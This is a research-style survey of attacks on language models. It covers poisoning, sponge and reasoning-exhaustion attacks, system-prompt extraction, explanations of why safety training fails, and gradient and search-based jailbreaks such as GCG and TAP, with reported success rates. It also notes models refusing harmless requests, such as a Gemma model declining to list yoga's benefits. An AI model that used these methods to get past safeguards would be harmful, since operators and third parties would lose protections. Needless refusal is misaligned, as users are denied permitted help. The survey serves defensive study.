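Tay, the best-known case of a chatbot embarrassing its maker, may have been a poisoning attack rather than an evasion attack. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it less than 24 hours later, after users had taught it to post offensive messages. Vassilev and colleagues classify the case as poisoning because Microsoft's system updated Tay in real time from its conversations. What one user wrote could therefore change what another user received. According to xAI, Grok's weights did not change in July 2025, so the same kind of public embarrassment came from the input alone.

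### Wrong, endless or costly output

Some attackers want to stop a service from working properly for other people. They may try to make its answers wrong in any way, as in an untargeted attack on a classifier, by looking for an input that maximises the average error. They may also want it to refuse or stop. Vassilev and colleagues describe planted instructions that forbid a chatbot from using its search function, or that make it replace letters in a retrieved text with look-alikes so that the next program cannot process the text.

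Geiping and colleagues found inputs of only 16 tokens that made LLaMA-2 end its answer before writing anything, whatever text came before the attack. They designed the inputs to make the model produce the special token that marks the end of an answer. They point out that such an attack could interrupt the work of a model with tools, and that in theory people could use it to shut down a system that had escaped their control. Other inputs made the model refuse regardless of the subject of the preceding text. They present these as a way to learn which subjects the developer's safety training had concentrated on, but such inputs could also make a chatbot unusable.

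For an attacker who wants to exhaust a service, the aim is

max over x of the average cost of the answer to x

where the cost may be time, electricity or money. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021) introduced this aim for neural networks in *Sponge Examples*. They saw two ways to make an input expensive. Unusual text breaks up into more tokens than ordinary text of the same length, and it can lead to longer output. Some hardware also saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that leaves fewer zeros inside the network costs more to process. With access to the network, the researchers searched for such inputs by gradient. Without it, they used a genetic algorithm, which measures the time or energy that each input takes, keeps the most expensive ones and recombines them.

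On language tasks, these inputs often increased energy use and response time by a factor of 30, while the effect on image classifiers was smaller. They raised the response time of Microsoft's online translator from one millisecond to six seconds. Shumailov and colleagues proposed that operators measure how much time or energy normal inputs take and cut off any input that takes far more.

Chatbots are more exposed than most of these earlier systems because the length of their answers has no natural limit. In the test by Geiping and colleagues, LLaMA-2's answers normally averaged 128 tokens, and the longest of 50 had 178. A 64-token attack raised the average about 47-fold, to 6,019. The researchers' target was a short, repeated greeting, but once the model departed from its usual format, it went on to write gibberish and did not stop. They attribute part of the result to their own set-up, which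 should have limited the length of answers more strictly.

Such a limit is harder to set for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A difficult question may need thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the operator cannot treat every long calculation as an attack. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) exploited this by placing an unrelated logical problem in a text that the model would consult. The model worked on the problem before answering the user's question. The attack increased the amount of reasoning by a factor of up to 18 on one set of questions and up to 46 on another. The targets included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The answers to the users' questions generally remained correct and contained nothing forbidden, so users would have had little reason to object and a filter for harmful content would have had little to flag.

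When an attack makes a model do extra reasoning, the operator pays for it. Natanzi and Tang use the term "denial-of-wallet" for attacks that run up a bill, and class them as attacks on availability, along with floods of requests and expensive loops of tool calls. Other users may notice nothing until the service slows down or the operator's budget runs out. Vassilev and colleagues also include increased computation in their availability category. The category therefore covers both loss of service to users and financial harm to the operator, which can be ruinous even while the service stays available.

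### Hidden instructions and private data

The last aim is to extract text that the attacker is not supposed to see. The targets Alt and colleagues list are the system prompt, other people's conversations, and the documents or databases that the model can consult. Unlike training data, these are or can become readable text in the model's input, so the model only has to copy them.

To extract a system prompt, an attacker must make the model output a specific target t, the system prompt, without knowing what it says. Geiping and colleagues searched for one input that made the model repeat as many known system prompts as possible, then tested it on prompts they hadn't used in the search. One attack had a success rate of 90%, even though an additional instruction told the model never to reveal its prompt. The rate fell to 55% when the model also had to email the prompt to the attacker through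 an imaginary connection. Attacks on two somewhat larger models reached 62% and 40%.

Attackers often don't need to compute an input to extract a model's prompt. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. Users can sometimes get the full text of a document that the operator only wanted the model to summarise in the same way.

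The damage from a leaked prompt depends on what it contains. Some companies regard their prompts as trade secrets, and Geiping and colleagues note that competitors can copy many small chatbot applications once they have the prompt. Natanzi and Tang consider a leak minor if the prompt contains only general advice on behaviour, but serious if it contains passwords, private data or rules that are easier to bypass once an attacker knows them. They advise developers to assume that users can recover the prompt and to keep secrets out of it.

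The table compares the five aims. The categories don't match exactly, and discrediting has no place of its own in either scheme.

| Aim | Who is mainly harmed | What counts as success | NIST objective | Closest tests by Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific output or action | User or operator | The chosen text appears, or the action takes place | Integrity | Misdirection |
| Any forbidden output | Often third parties | A judge finds a usable restricted answer | Misuse enablement | Jailbreak |
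| Discrediting | Operator | One output that embarrasses in public | None; usually integrity or misuse enablement | Profanity, misinformation |
| Degrading or exhausting the service | Operator and other users | More errors, refusals or costs | Availability; integrity for some wrong answers | Denial of service, control |
| Revealing hidden text | Operator, or users whose data leaks | An accurate copy of the text | Privacy | Extraction |

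### How much a rare failure matters

A safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts is nearly perfect against exhaustion attacks. If one in a thousand of an attacker's requests to LLaMA-2 produced an answer of 6,019 tokens and the rest produced answers of normal length, the average answer would be about 134 tokens, 5% longer than normal. The attacker would need a much more reliable attack to do real damage. If half the requests worked, the average would be about 3,070 tokens, or 24 times the normal length. The operator can therefore concentrate on averages and totals by setting a maximum length for each answer and a spending limit for each user, neither of which requires recognising an attack.

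The same failure rate gives an attacker who wants to discredit the operator a good chance of success within a day. A spending limit slows one persistent user but has no effect on thousands of curious ones. The operator can make embarrassing outputs rarer and remove a faulty chatbot quickly, as DPD did, but screenshots of its output may already have spread.

A rare failure is also enough when the attacker can keep what he gains. One accurate answer to a forbidden question is useful no matter how many refusals came before it, provided the attacker can tell that it is accurate. A stolen system prompt stays useful until the operator changes it. In these cases, it helps to limit how often someone can try and to suspend accounts that keep trying.

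The number of people exposed also matters when actions are irreversible. A third party who hides an instruction on a web page may get only one chance with each reader's assistant. If 10,000 people ask their assistants to process the page and the instruction works on 1% of them, 100 people suffer the full damage. For this reason, Geiping and colleagues argue that current models should not carry out decisions on their own. A dealer can let a chatbot discuss refunds but require an employee to approve every payment. An attacker may then get the chatbot to promise a refund in every conversation without receiving any money.

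## Why safety-trained models can be moved by their input

A safety-trained language model can still write the text it refuses to give. Training only changes how likely each answer is, and the input changes this too, so a suitable input can partly undo the training. Researchers have looked for the reason in the goals and data of training, the opening words of the model's answers, its internal activity, and the mathematics of probability. These explanations mostly describe the same failures at different levels, so several can be true at once, but they suggest different remedies.

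### Conflicting goals and uneven training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is *competing objectives*. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an input can make these aims conflict. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to claim that cats are dogs. A user asks for an article making that claim and adds that the answer must open with an enthusiastic yes. The opening is harmless in itself, so the training in following instructions favours writing it. A refusal is then an unlikely continuation, because people rarely agree to something and refuse it in the next sentence, so the model will probably write the article.

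The other reason is *mismatched generalization*. The main training run uses far more, and more varied, text than safety training does, so a model has abilities that safety training never covered. For example, GPT-4 could read and answer questions written in Base64, a standard code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in Base64, so the model could understand such a request without having learned to refuse it.

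Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks on three leading models of early 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and tried 30 methods on each, including the unaltered request as a control. They labelled every output by hand as a refusal, an answer or unclear, but did not judge the quality of the answers.

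GPT-4 answered 3% of the unaltered requests and Claude answered none. The most effective attack on GPT-4, which combined several simple attacks, got answers to 94% of the requests from GPT-4 and 81% from Claude. On 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, the rates were 93% and 87%. An attacker who could choose the best method for each request would have succeeded on all 32 original requests with every model. These models are long out of date, so the rates do not describe current ones.

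Some smaller comparisons in the study give more evidence about the causes. Telling GPT-4 to begin with an agreeable sentence worked on 22% of the requests, compared with 6% for a plain greeting. Rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25%, and the same rules reversed worked on none. Encoding both the request and the answer in Base64 worked on 34%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo it worked on only 3%, and 91% of the outcomes were unclear, mostly because the weaker model could not understand the encoding.

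Claude refused every request in the role-play attacks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It even refused a harmless control request framed the same way. Other kinds of attack still worked, which is what we would expect if safety training protects mainly against the kinds of input it includes.

Wei and colleagues could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their training data. An attack based on a hypothesis may succeed for a different reason. The two causes are also hard to tell apart from a model's output, because either can produce the same text. In BSI's example, a user claiming to be an English teacher got a model to write an article about cats being dogs by asking for fiction. Perhaps the goal of being helpful outweighed the company's rule, or perhaps the training data contained too few examples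 of such rules applied to classroom exercises. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalization, from attacks that combine techniques a model resists individually.

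### Refusals that depend on the first few words

If an agreeable opening can lead a model to comply in the rest of its answer, refusals must depend heavily on how the answer starts. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured this in small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma by comparing each chat model with its base model, which had not been through safety training.

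Llama's chat model began its answers to 96% of 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. The base model, which had no safety training, answered 69% of the requests harmfully. When researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, that figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording, because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore make a model appear safe merely by making a few opening words more likely.

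To find out whether real training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues gave the chat model and the base model the same harmful request and the same harmful answer, one token at a time. At each position they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p is the chat model's probability and q is the base model's. D is zero when the models agree completely. Suppose the only possible tokens are "Sorry" and "Cats". If the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 10% and the chat model gives it 90%, D is about 1.76 (using natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 50% and 55% instead, D is 0.005. In both Llama and Gemma, D was much higher for the first few tokens of the harmful answer than for later ones. Qi and colleagues call this pattern *shallow safety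 alignment*.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training that makes "Cats" almost impossible as a first word therefore makes "Cats are dogs" almost impossible too, even if "are" and "dogs" remain as likely as before once "Cats" is there. If an attacker can supply the first word, the training does little to prevent the rest, and some interfaces let users write the beginning of the model's answer. In tests, Llama's chat model continued a harmful answer harmfully in 42% of cases when given the first five tokens, and in 57% when given the first 40.

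Qi and colleagues trace the problem to how developers train refusals. People who write example answers do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, developers reward or penalise answers the model has produced itself. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so developers rarely penalise it for continuing one.

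The researchers then trained Llama's chat model further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the refusal in the training example came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, which taught the model to stop partway through such an answer and refuse. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack worked.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
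|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computed string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed settings for picking tokens at random | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The cost in usefulness was small. In a comparison with an older model's answers, the share that Llama won fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The attacks that supply an opening almost stopped working, which supports the explanation. The computed string still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests, so shallow refusals cannot be the only weakness. Deeper training also offers little protection against a well-disguised request, because nothing triggers a refusal at any point if the model does not identify the request as forbidden. The experiment used one small model, but *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result with three models. Its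 training method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens, and the models resisted supplied openings better.

Even when a model's refusals are shallow, its internal activity can still indicate that an answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted, partway through an answer, the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. The model's internal activity at those tokens distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the difference became clearer as the answer grew longer. Activity at the ordinary words of the answer gave a much weaker signal.

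### A direction inside the model

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, for every token it processes. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list, and some directions correspond to concepts such as sentiment or topic.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models ranging in size from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model's activations, they found a direction that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones and controls refusal. When they strengthened this direction, the models refused harmless requests too. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. When they suppressed it, the models largely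 stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on most tests of general ability barely changed. Refusal in these models thus depends on a narrow mechanism that can fail without the model losing its other abilities.

An input can have an effect similar to interfering with activations directly, which is not an evasion attack because it requires control of the model. Arditi and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 128 harmful instructions in three versions: unaltered, with a computed string at the end, and with a random string of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly active with the unaltered instructions and with the random strings. With the computed string, it was about as weak as for harmless requests.

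Arditi and colleagues also examined the model's attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. The eight heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction drew mainly on the harmful instruction, but when the computed string was present, they drew on the string instead. This shows how one attack worked on one model, and other attacks may work differently. The researchers do not claim a full explanation, and they leave open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger".

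Later research has revised the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for safety and content rules were more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. The paper explains that the directions have a shared core, while features specific to each kind shape the style of the refusal.

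*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two other revisions to the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and reported that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful. That fits the signal *Any-Depth Alignment* found late in harmful answers. A single direction therefore remains a useful approximation for controlling refusal in many open models, but it does not fully explain how they recognise harm.

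If a model's activations indicate that a request is harmful even when the model answers it, a developer with access to those activations could use them to detect the attack. This would not help with a request disguised so that the activations don't indicate harm.

### A proof that some prompt will work

None of these findings rules out that better training could solve the problem. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that training cannot solve it if it only makes a behaviour rarer. Their theorem treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

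P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ the well-behaved one, and α the share of the bad source before anyone types a prompt. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero, though it may be tiny.
- The bad source stays bad. After any prompt at all, its average score is no higher than some negative number γ.
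- The sources stay distinguishable. However much text the bad source has already produced, its next sentence still differs from what the good source would write, by a divergence that averages more than β.

Under these assumptions, for any small number ε, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The length of that prompt in sentences is

(1/β) × [ log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ]

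The idea resembles guessing who wrote an anonymous letter. Suppose a model is a mixture of an encyclopedist and a joker who insists that cats are dogs, and the joker's share is one in a million. Suppose also that the joker is ten times as likely as the encyclopedist to write a typical joker sentence. After six such sentences in the prompt, the two are about equally likely to be the author. After eight, the joker is about 100 times more likely, so the model will almost certainly continue as the joker. If training reduced the joker's share to one in a trillion, an attacker would need only six more sentences to get the same result.

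Wolf and colleagues extend the result to other settings under some extra assumptions. A protective system prompt lengthens the required attack roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the attacker has to add more text to outweigh the model's well-behaved replies. If the operator generates n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attack needs just (log n)/β more sentences.

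The assumption about α is easy to accept for most deployed models, since a language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability. The other two assumptions are much stronger. Wolf and colleagues point out that a model learns from many sources, polite and rude, and can imitate them, but the theorem requires a source that stays bad after every possible prompt. A model that became more cautious the more a prompt looked like an attack might contain no such source. The theorem also concerns how sentences score for a behaviour, so it does not show that a prompt can extract a correct answer to a difficult question.

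Nobody knows how to separate a real model into these parts, so Wolf and colleagues tested the theory with a stand-in. They fine-tuned a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to be disagreeable, then used the copy's text as prompts for the original. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what their estimates of α and β predicted. A standard protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. These results fit the theory but do not confirm its assumptions, because the copy was not a component of the original.

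In the same experiments, the estimate of β was about five times higher for the chat model than for the base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with the right text.

The theorem does not cover a deployed product's protections outside the model, such as filters and account suspensions. Limiting prompt length would do little, since the predicted prompts are short. The proof also does not guarantee that an attacker can find the right prompt. It constructs one by drawing text from the bad source, which an outsider does not have, although a substitute worked well enough for Llama 2. The theorem gives a reason to doubt that training alone can guarantee safe behaviour, but it does not measure how hard a particular product is to attack.

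### Larger models

Wei and colleagues expected that larger models would not solve the problem. A larger model still has conflicting training goals, and it gains abilities that safety training may not cover, as happened with Base64.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested how model size affects robustness to attacks. It used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. In most tests, the models classified text, for example as spam or not spam, because this gives a clear measure of success. Each attack added a short string to the text and succeeded if it changed a correct label to a wrong one.

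Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, an attack that fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. Size made no difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words. In the one test of refusals, which used Qwen2.5 chat models, larger models resisted better. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, since larger models learn more from each training example.

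Their experiments with adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked examples, support this view. On several tasks, five rounds of training reduced the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of resistance. After training on attack strings at the very end of the text, larger models were also better at resisting strings near the end. But no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning, so even the largest had learned a defence that didn't extend to every position in the text.

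For any model size, the attacker still had the advantage. When the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate without doubling theirs. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it might eventually pass to defenders if the trend continues. That projection extends results from fairly small classifiers to much larger models, and it assumes that the defender trains against attacks similar to the ones they will face.

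### Models that reason before answering

Developers can vary how much computation a reasoning model spends on its intermediate steps. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more reasoning made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. OpenAI's own researchers ran the tests and did not train the models against the attacks.

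Many of the tests used arithmetic, so the results were indisputable. The model had to solve a problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct number plus one, or the correct number times seven. One method filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. For a given number of examples, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. In some tests it rose at first, probably because the model needed a little reasoning even to follow the attacker's pattern. More reasoning also reduced the success rate of instructions planted in web pages, to zero in most settings.

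Results with human attackers were less clear-cut. Forty testers tried to get forbidden content from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but between 15.6 and 16.8 at the three levels in between, with no steady increase. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

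Reasoning made little difference when an automated attacker could reword harmful requests. The attacker often found a version that the model could answer without clearly breaking its rules, while the judge still counted the answer as relevant to the original request. Zaremba and colleagues blame this on a mismatch between the judge and the model's rules. They think longer reasoning helps a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case but can't supply a missing rule or make a vague one precise. An attacker may also get the model to reason less. The researchers found a prompt that did this, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. Operators can watch for answers that involved unusually little reasoning.

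Reasoning can give attackers another target. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also protected smaller open models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, as long as the attacker could not access the reasoning. When the attacker could, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Every extra token is another chance to reveal something forbidden, so the risk builds up as it does over repeated attacks. A model could give away the information in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer.

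How much a model gains from reasoning also depends on its earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most when a model was already fairly robust and when the parts of an attack resembled its training data. Model size did not explain the difference. This fits mismatched generalization, since reasoning can combine familiar parts in new ways but has fewer of them to combine when the input is unlike anything in training. The study therefore recommends training on adversarial examples to get more protection from the same amount of reasoning. All these measurements come from models released by 2025, so they show what reasoning can contribute but not how well the newest models resist attacks.

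## Attacks computed by optimisation and automated search

An attacker can leave the search for a working input to a computer, provided there is a number that measures progress. For text, that number is usually the probability that the model replies with a chosen target. Let r be the request, s the tokens the attacker adds to it, and t the target. The attacker looks for

min over s of [ −log p(t | r + s) ]

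The quantity in brackets is the loss. Minimising it maximises the probability, and the logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum with one term per token.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to repeat "Cats are dogs", which it normally declines to do, and each word is one token. "Cats" has a probability of only 0.02 as the first token, because the model is far more likely to start with a refusal. After "Cats", the probability of "are" is 0.9, and after "Cats are", the probability of "dogs" is 0.95. The whole target has a probability of 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.017, and its loss is 3.91 + 0.11 + 0.05 = 4.07.

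If the added tokens raise the probability of the first target token to 0.6, the probability of the whole target rises to 0.51 and the loss falls to 0.67. Making the other two target tokens certain would only reduce the loss to 3.91. The first token accounts for 96% of the original loss, so the search mostly works by making that token more likely. Shallow refusals are easy to bypass with this method because they depend on the opening words.

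A one-token target would be too short, however. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) pointed out that if the target were just "Sure", the added text could tell the model to forget the question and tell a joke, and the model would agree without answering the question. Their target was instead an agreeable opening that also repeats the request. They decided against a complete answer because it would be only one of many acceptable answers and would fit only one request. An agreeable opening is easy to adapt to other requests.

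### From gradients to token swaps

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Tokens can't change gradually as pixels can, but an attacker with the model's weights can adjust their embeddings smoothly. Zou and colleagues found such attacks relatively easy. However, the adjusted embeddings usually lie between those of real tokens, so they correspond to no text, and a public chatbot accepts only text. Converting them to real tokens removes most of the attack's effect. Two earlier methods of this kind, PEZ and GBDA, failed to make either of two chat models produce any of 100 target texts exactly.

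The alternative is to keep the text as it is and use the gradient only to estimate what a swap would do. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, tried this on a classifier that sorted news reports by topic and processed them one character at a time. The classifier represented each character as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the character present and 0 everywhere else. Replacing a with b moves the 1 from one entry to another. If g is the gradient of the loss for each entry, the estimated change in the loss is

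g(b) − g(a)

A single gradient calculation gives this estimate for every possible swap in the text. Measuring the effects exactly would mean running the classifier once for each swap, or 13,800 times for a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet.

Changing one letter in the word "mood" made the classifier switch its label for a report about the township of Soweto from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Science/Technology", with 95% confidence. For longer attacks, Ebrahimi and colleagues used *beam search*, which keeps several of the best partial solutions at each step. This method fooled the classifier on more than 90% of reports, even counting only wrong labels given with at least 90% confidence. Human readers hardly noticed a difference, and their median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

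Swapping whole words was much harder, because a new word can change the meaning and so the correct label. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only close synonyms, one or two swaps fooled a classifier of film reviews in 2% of cases. Jailbreaks don't have to preserve meaning, but Zou and colleagues suspect that researchers' concern with doing so held back attacks on language models for years.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a short sequence of tokens that would work in front of any input. They minimised the average loss over a batch of inputs, used the gradient to shortlist replacements for each token, and chose among them by beam search. Three added words cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86% to 29%. In another test, models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another,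 contradicted it or did neither. Adding a single common word made one model label 99% of the "follows" pairs as contradictions. The triggers matched a known pattern in the training data, where certain words tended to appear with certain labels.

*Greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), the method of Zou and colleagues, applies the same principle to refusals. It places arbitrary tokens after the request and uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each one. It then randomly samples single swaps from all the lists, runs the model on each resulting text, and keeps the text with the lowest actual loss. It repeats the process from that text.

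The runs are necessary because the gradient's estimates are poor. Suppose it predicts that three swaps will lower the loss by 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5. When the attacker tries them, the first may raise the loss by 0.3, while the second lowers it by 0.1 and the third by 0.6. The third swap is the best despite having the smallest predicted drop, so the gradient only has to be accurate enough to get that swap onto the list.

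AutoPrompt, GCG's closest forerunner, considers only one position at each step, whereas GCG samples from all of them. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods, again using 100 texts that the model had to produce exactly. This small change raised the success rate from 25% to 88% on Vicuna, an open chat model, and from 3% to 57% on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

The method takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues cite 500 steps with 512 trials each, or about 256,000 evaluations of the model, for a suffix of only 20 tokens. Even so, each step tests less than 0.1% of the possible single-token swaps, which number about 640,000 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

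### Searching without the weights

An attacker without the weights can't compute gradients but can still try inputs and keep the better ones. Nasr and colleagues describe nearly all attacks that search this way, including GCG and the work of human experts, as one loop. The attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the most promising and updates the method for generating the next ones. If the product reveals token probabilities, the score can be the probability of a target output. Otherwise, a judge has to rate the reply, for example from 1 to 10.

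Genetic search creates new prompts by altering or combining the best ones. Shumailov and colleagues used it to find inputs that take a lot of computation to process. Random changes usually ruin a sentence, so Nasr and colleagues had a language model suggest the changes instead.

In reinforcement learning attacks, the attacker trains the language model that writes the candidate prompts. After each round, the attacker updates its weights to make prompts like the successful ones more likely. The target model stays the same. This is still a black-box attack because the attacker needs only the weights of their own model, not the target's.

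A third approach changes no model's weights and relies on the attacking model's ability to learn from feedback within a conversation. *Tree of Attacks with Pruning* (TAP) uses three language models: an attacker, a target and a judge. The attacker writes several variants of a prompt, the judge scores the target's reply to each, and the program keeps only the variants that score best. The attacker then uses the replies and scores to write new variants of the remaining prompts.

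Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, show how this loop can go wrong. They tested attacks that hide instructions in content that a model with tools will process, and they could check directly whether the model had carried out the unwanted action. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, rated every attack that worked as successful, but it gave the same rating to many that failed. Of the attacks it rated as successful, only 52% had worked against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 29% against GPT-5. A search that relies on such a judge spends much of its time improving prompts that don't work.

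The attacking model may also refuse because of its own safety training. At first, 37% of failed searches with GPT-5-mini as the attacker ended without a usable prompt. In other cases the model wrote a correctly formatted prompt but included a warning telling the target not to trust the instructions that followed. Hofer and colleagues reduced these problems by changing the attacker's instructions and the scoring, and found that the more capable GPT-5 refused less often.

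### Universality and transfer

An attack can do more damage if it works on many requests or models, because the attacker doesn't have to repeat the search for each one. Zou and colleagues computed a single suffix for 25 requests using the sum of their losses, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They reported that on 100 requests not used in the search, the suffix succeeded 98% of the time with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2.

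The researchers then computed three suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial chatbots whose weights they had not seen. They computed two of the suffixes on two versions of Vicuna, and the third on those plus two versions of Guanaco. The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests that each chatbot answered. The last column counts a request as answered if any one of the three suffixes worked, or all three joined together.

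| Model | Request alone | Best of the three suffixes | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These were remarkable results for 2023, though Zou and colleagues give a likely explanation for the high figures on OpenAI's models. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it was partly a copy of the system under attack, and research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer especially well between a model and its copies. Transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the source models did not rise again, which suggests that the suffix was adapting to peculiarities of those models. The long joined suffix worked on GPT-3.5,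 but GPT-4 often replied to it only with a request for clarification.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the attack on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, and noted that OpenAI might have patched its models since the original work. Suffixes computed on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on some of the open models but had no effect on Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model or on the larger Gemma model. Suffixes did not transfer in either direction between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

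The type of safety training mattered greatly. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers resisted nearly all attacks. Even suffixes computed directly on the larger Llama 2 raised its share of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points. Models trained only to imitate good answers refused plain requests but easily complied when a computed suffix was added. Meade and colleagues used more varied requests and a stricter judge than the earlier study, which may explain some of the difference in results. They claim only that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that transfer to well-trained models, not that no such suffixes exist.

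A larger experiment shows why both studies could be right. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) computed 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tested them on the other requests. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes computed on Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen 2.5 suffixes did on Llama 3.2. Results from tests of only a few suffixes on a few models could therefore vary widely.

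Ball and colleagues looked for what the successful cases had in common, using the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found in the activations of chat models. If v is that direction, a the model's activations for the plain request and b its activations for the request with the suffix, then

push = a·v − b·v

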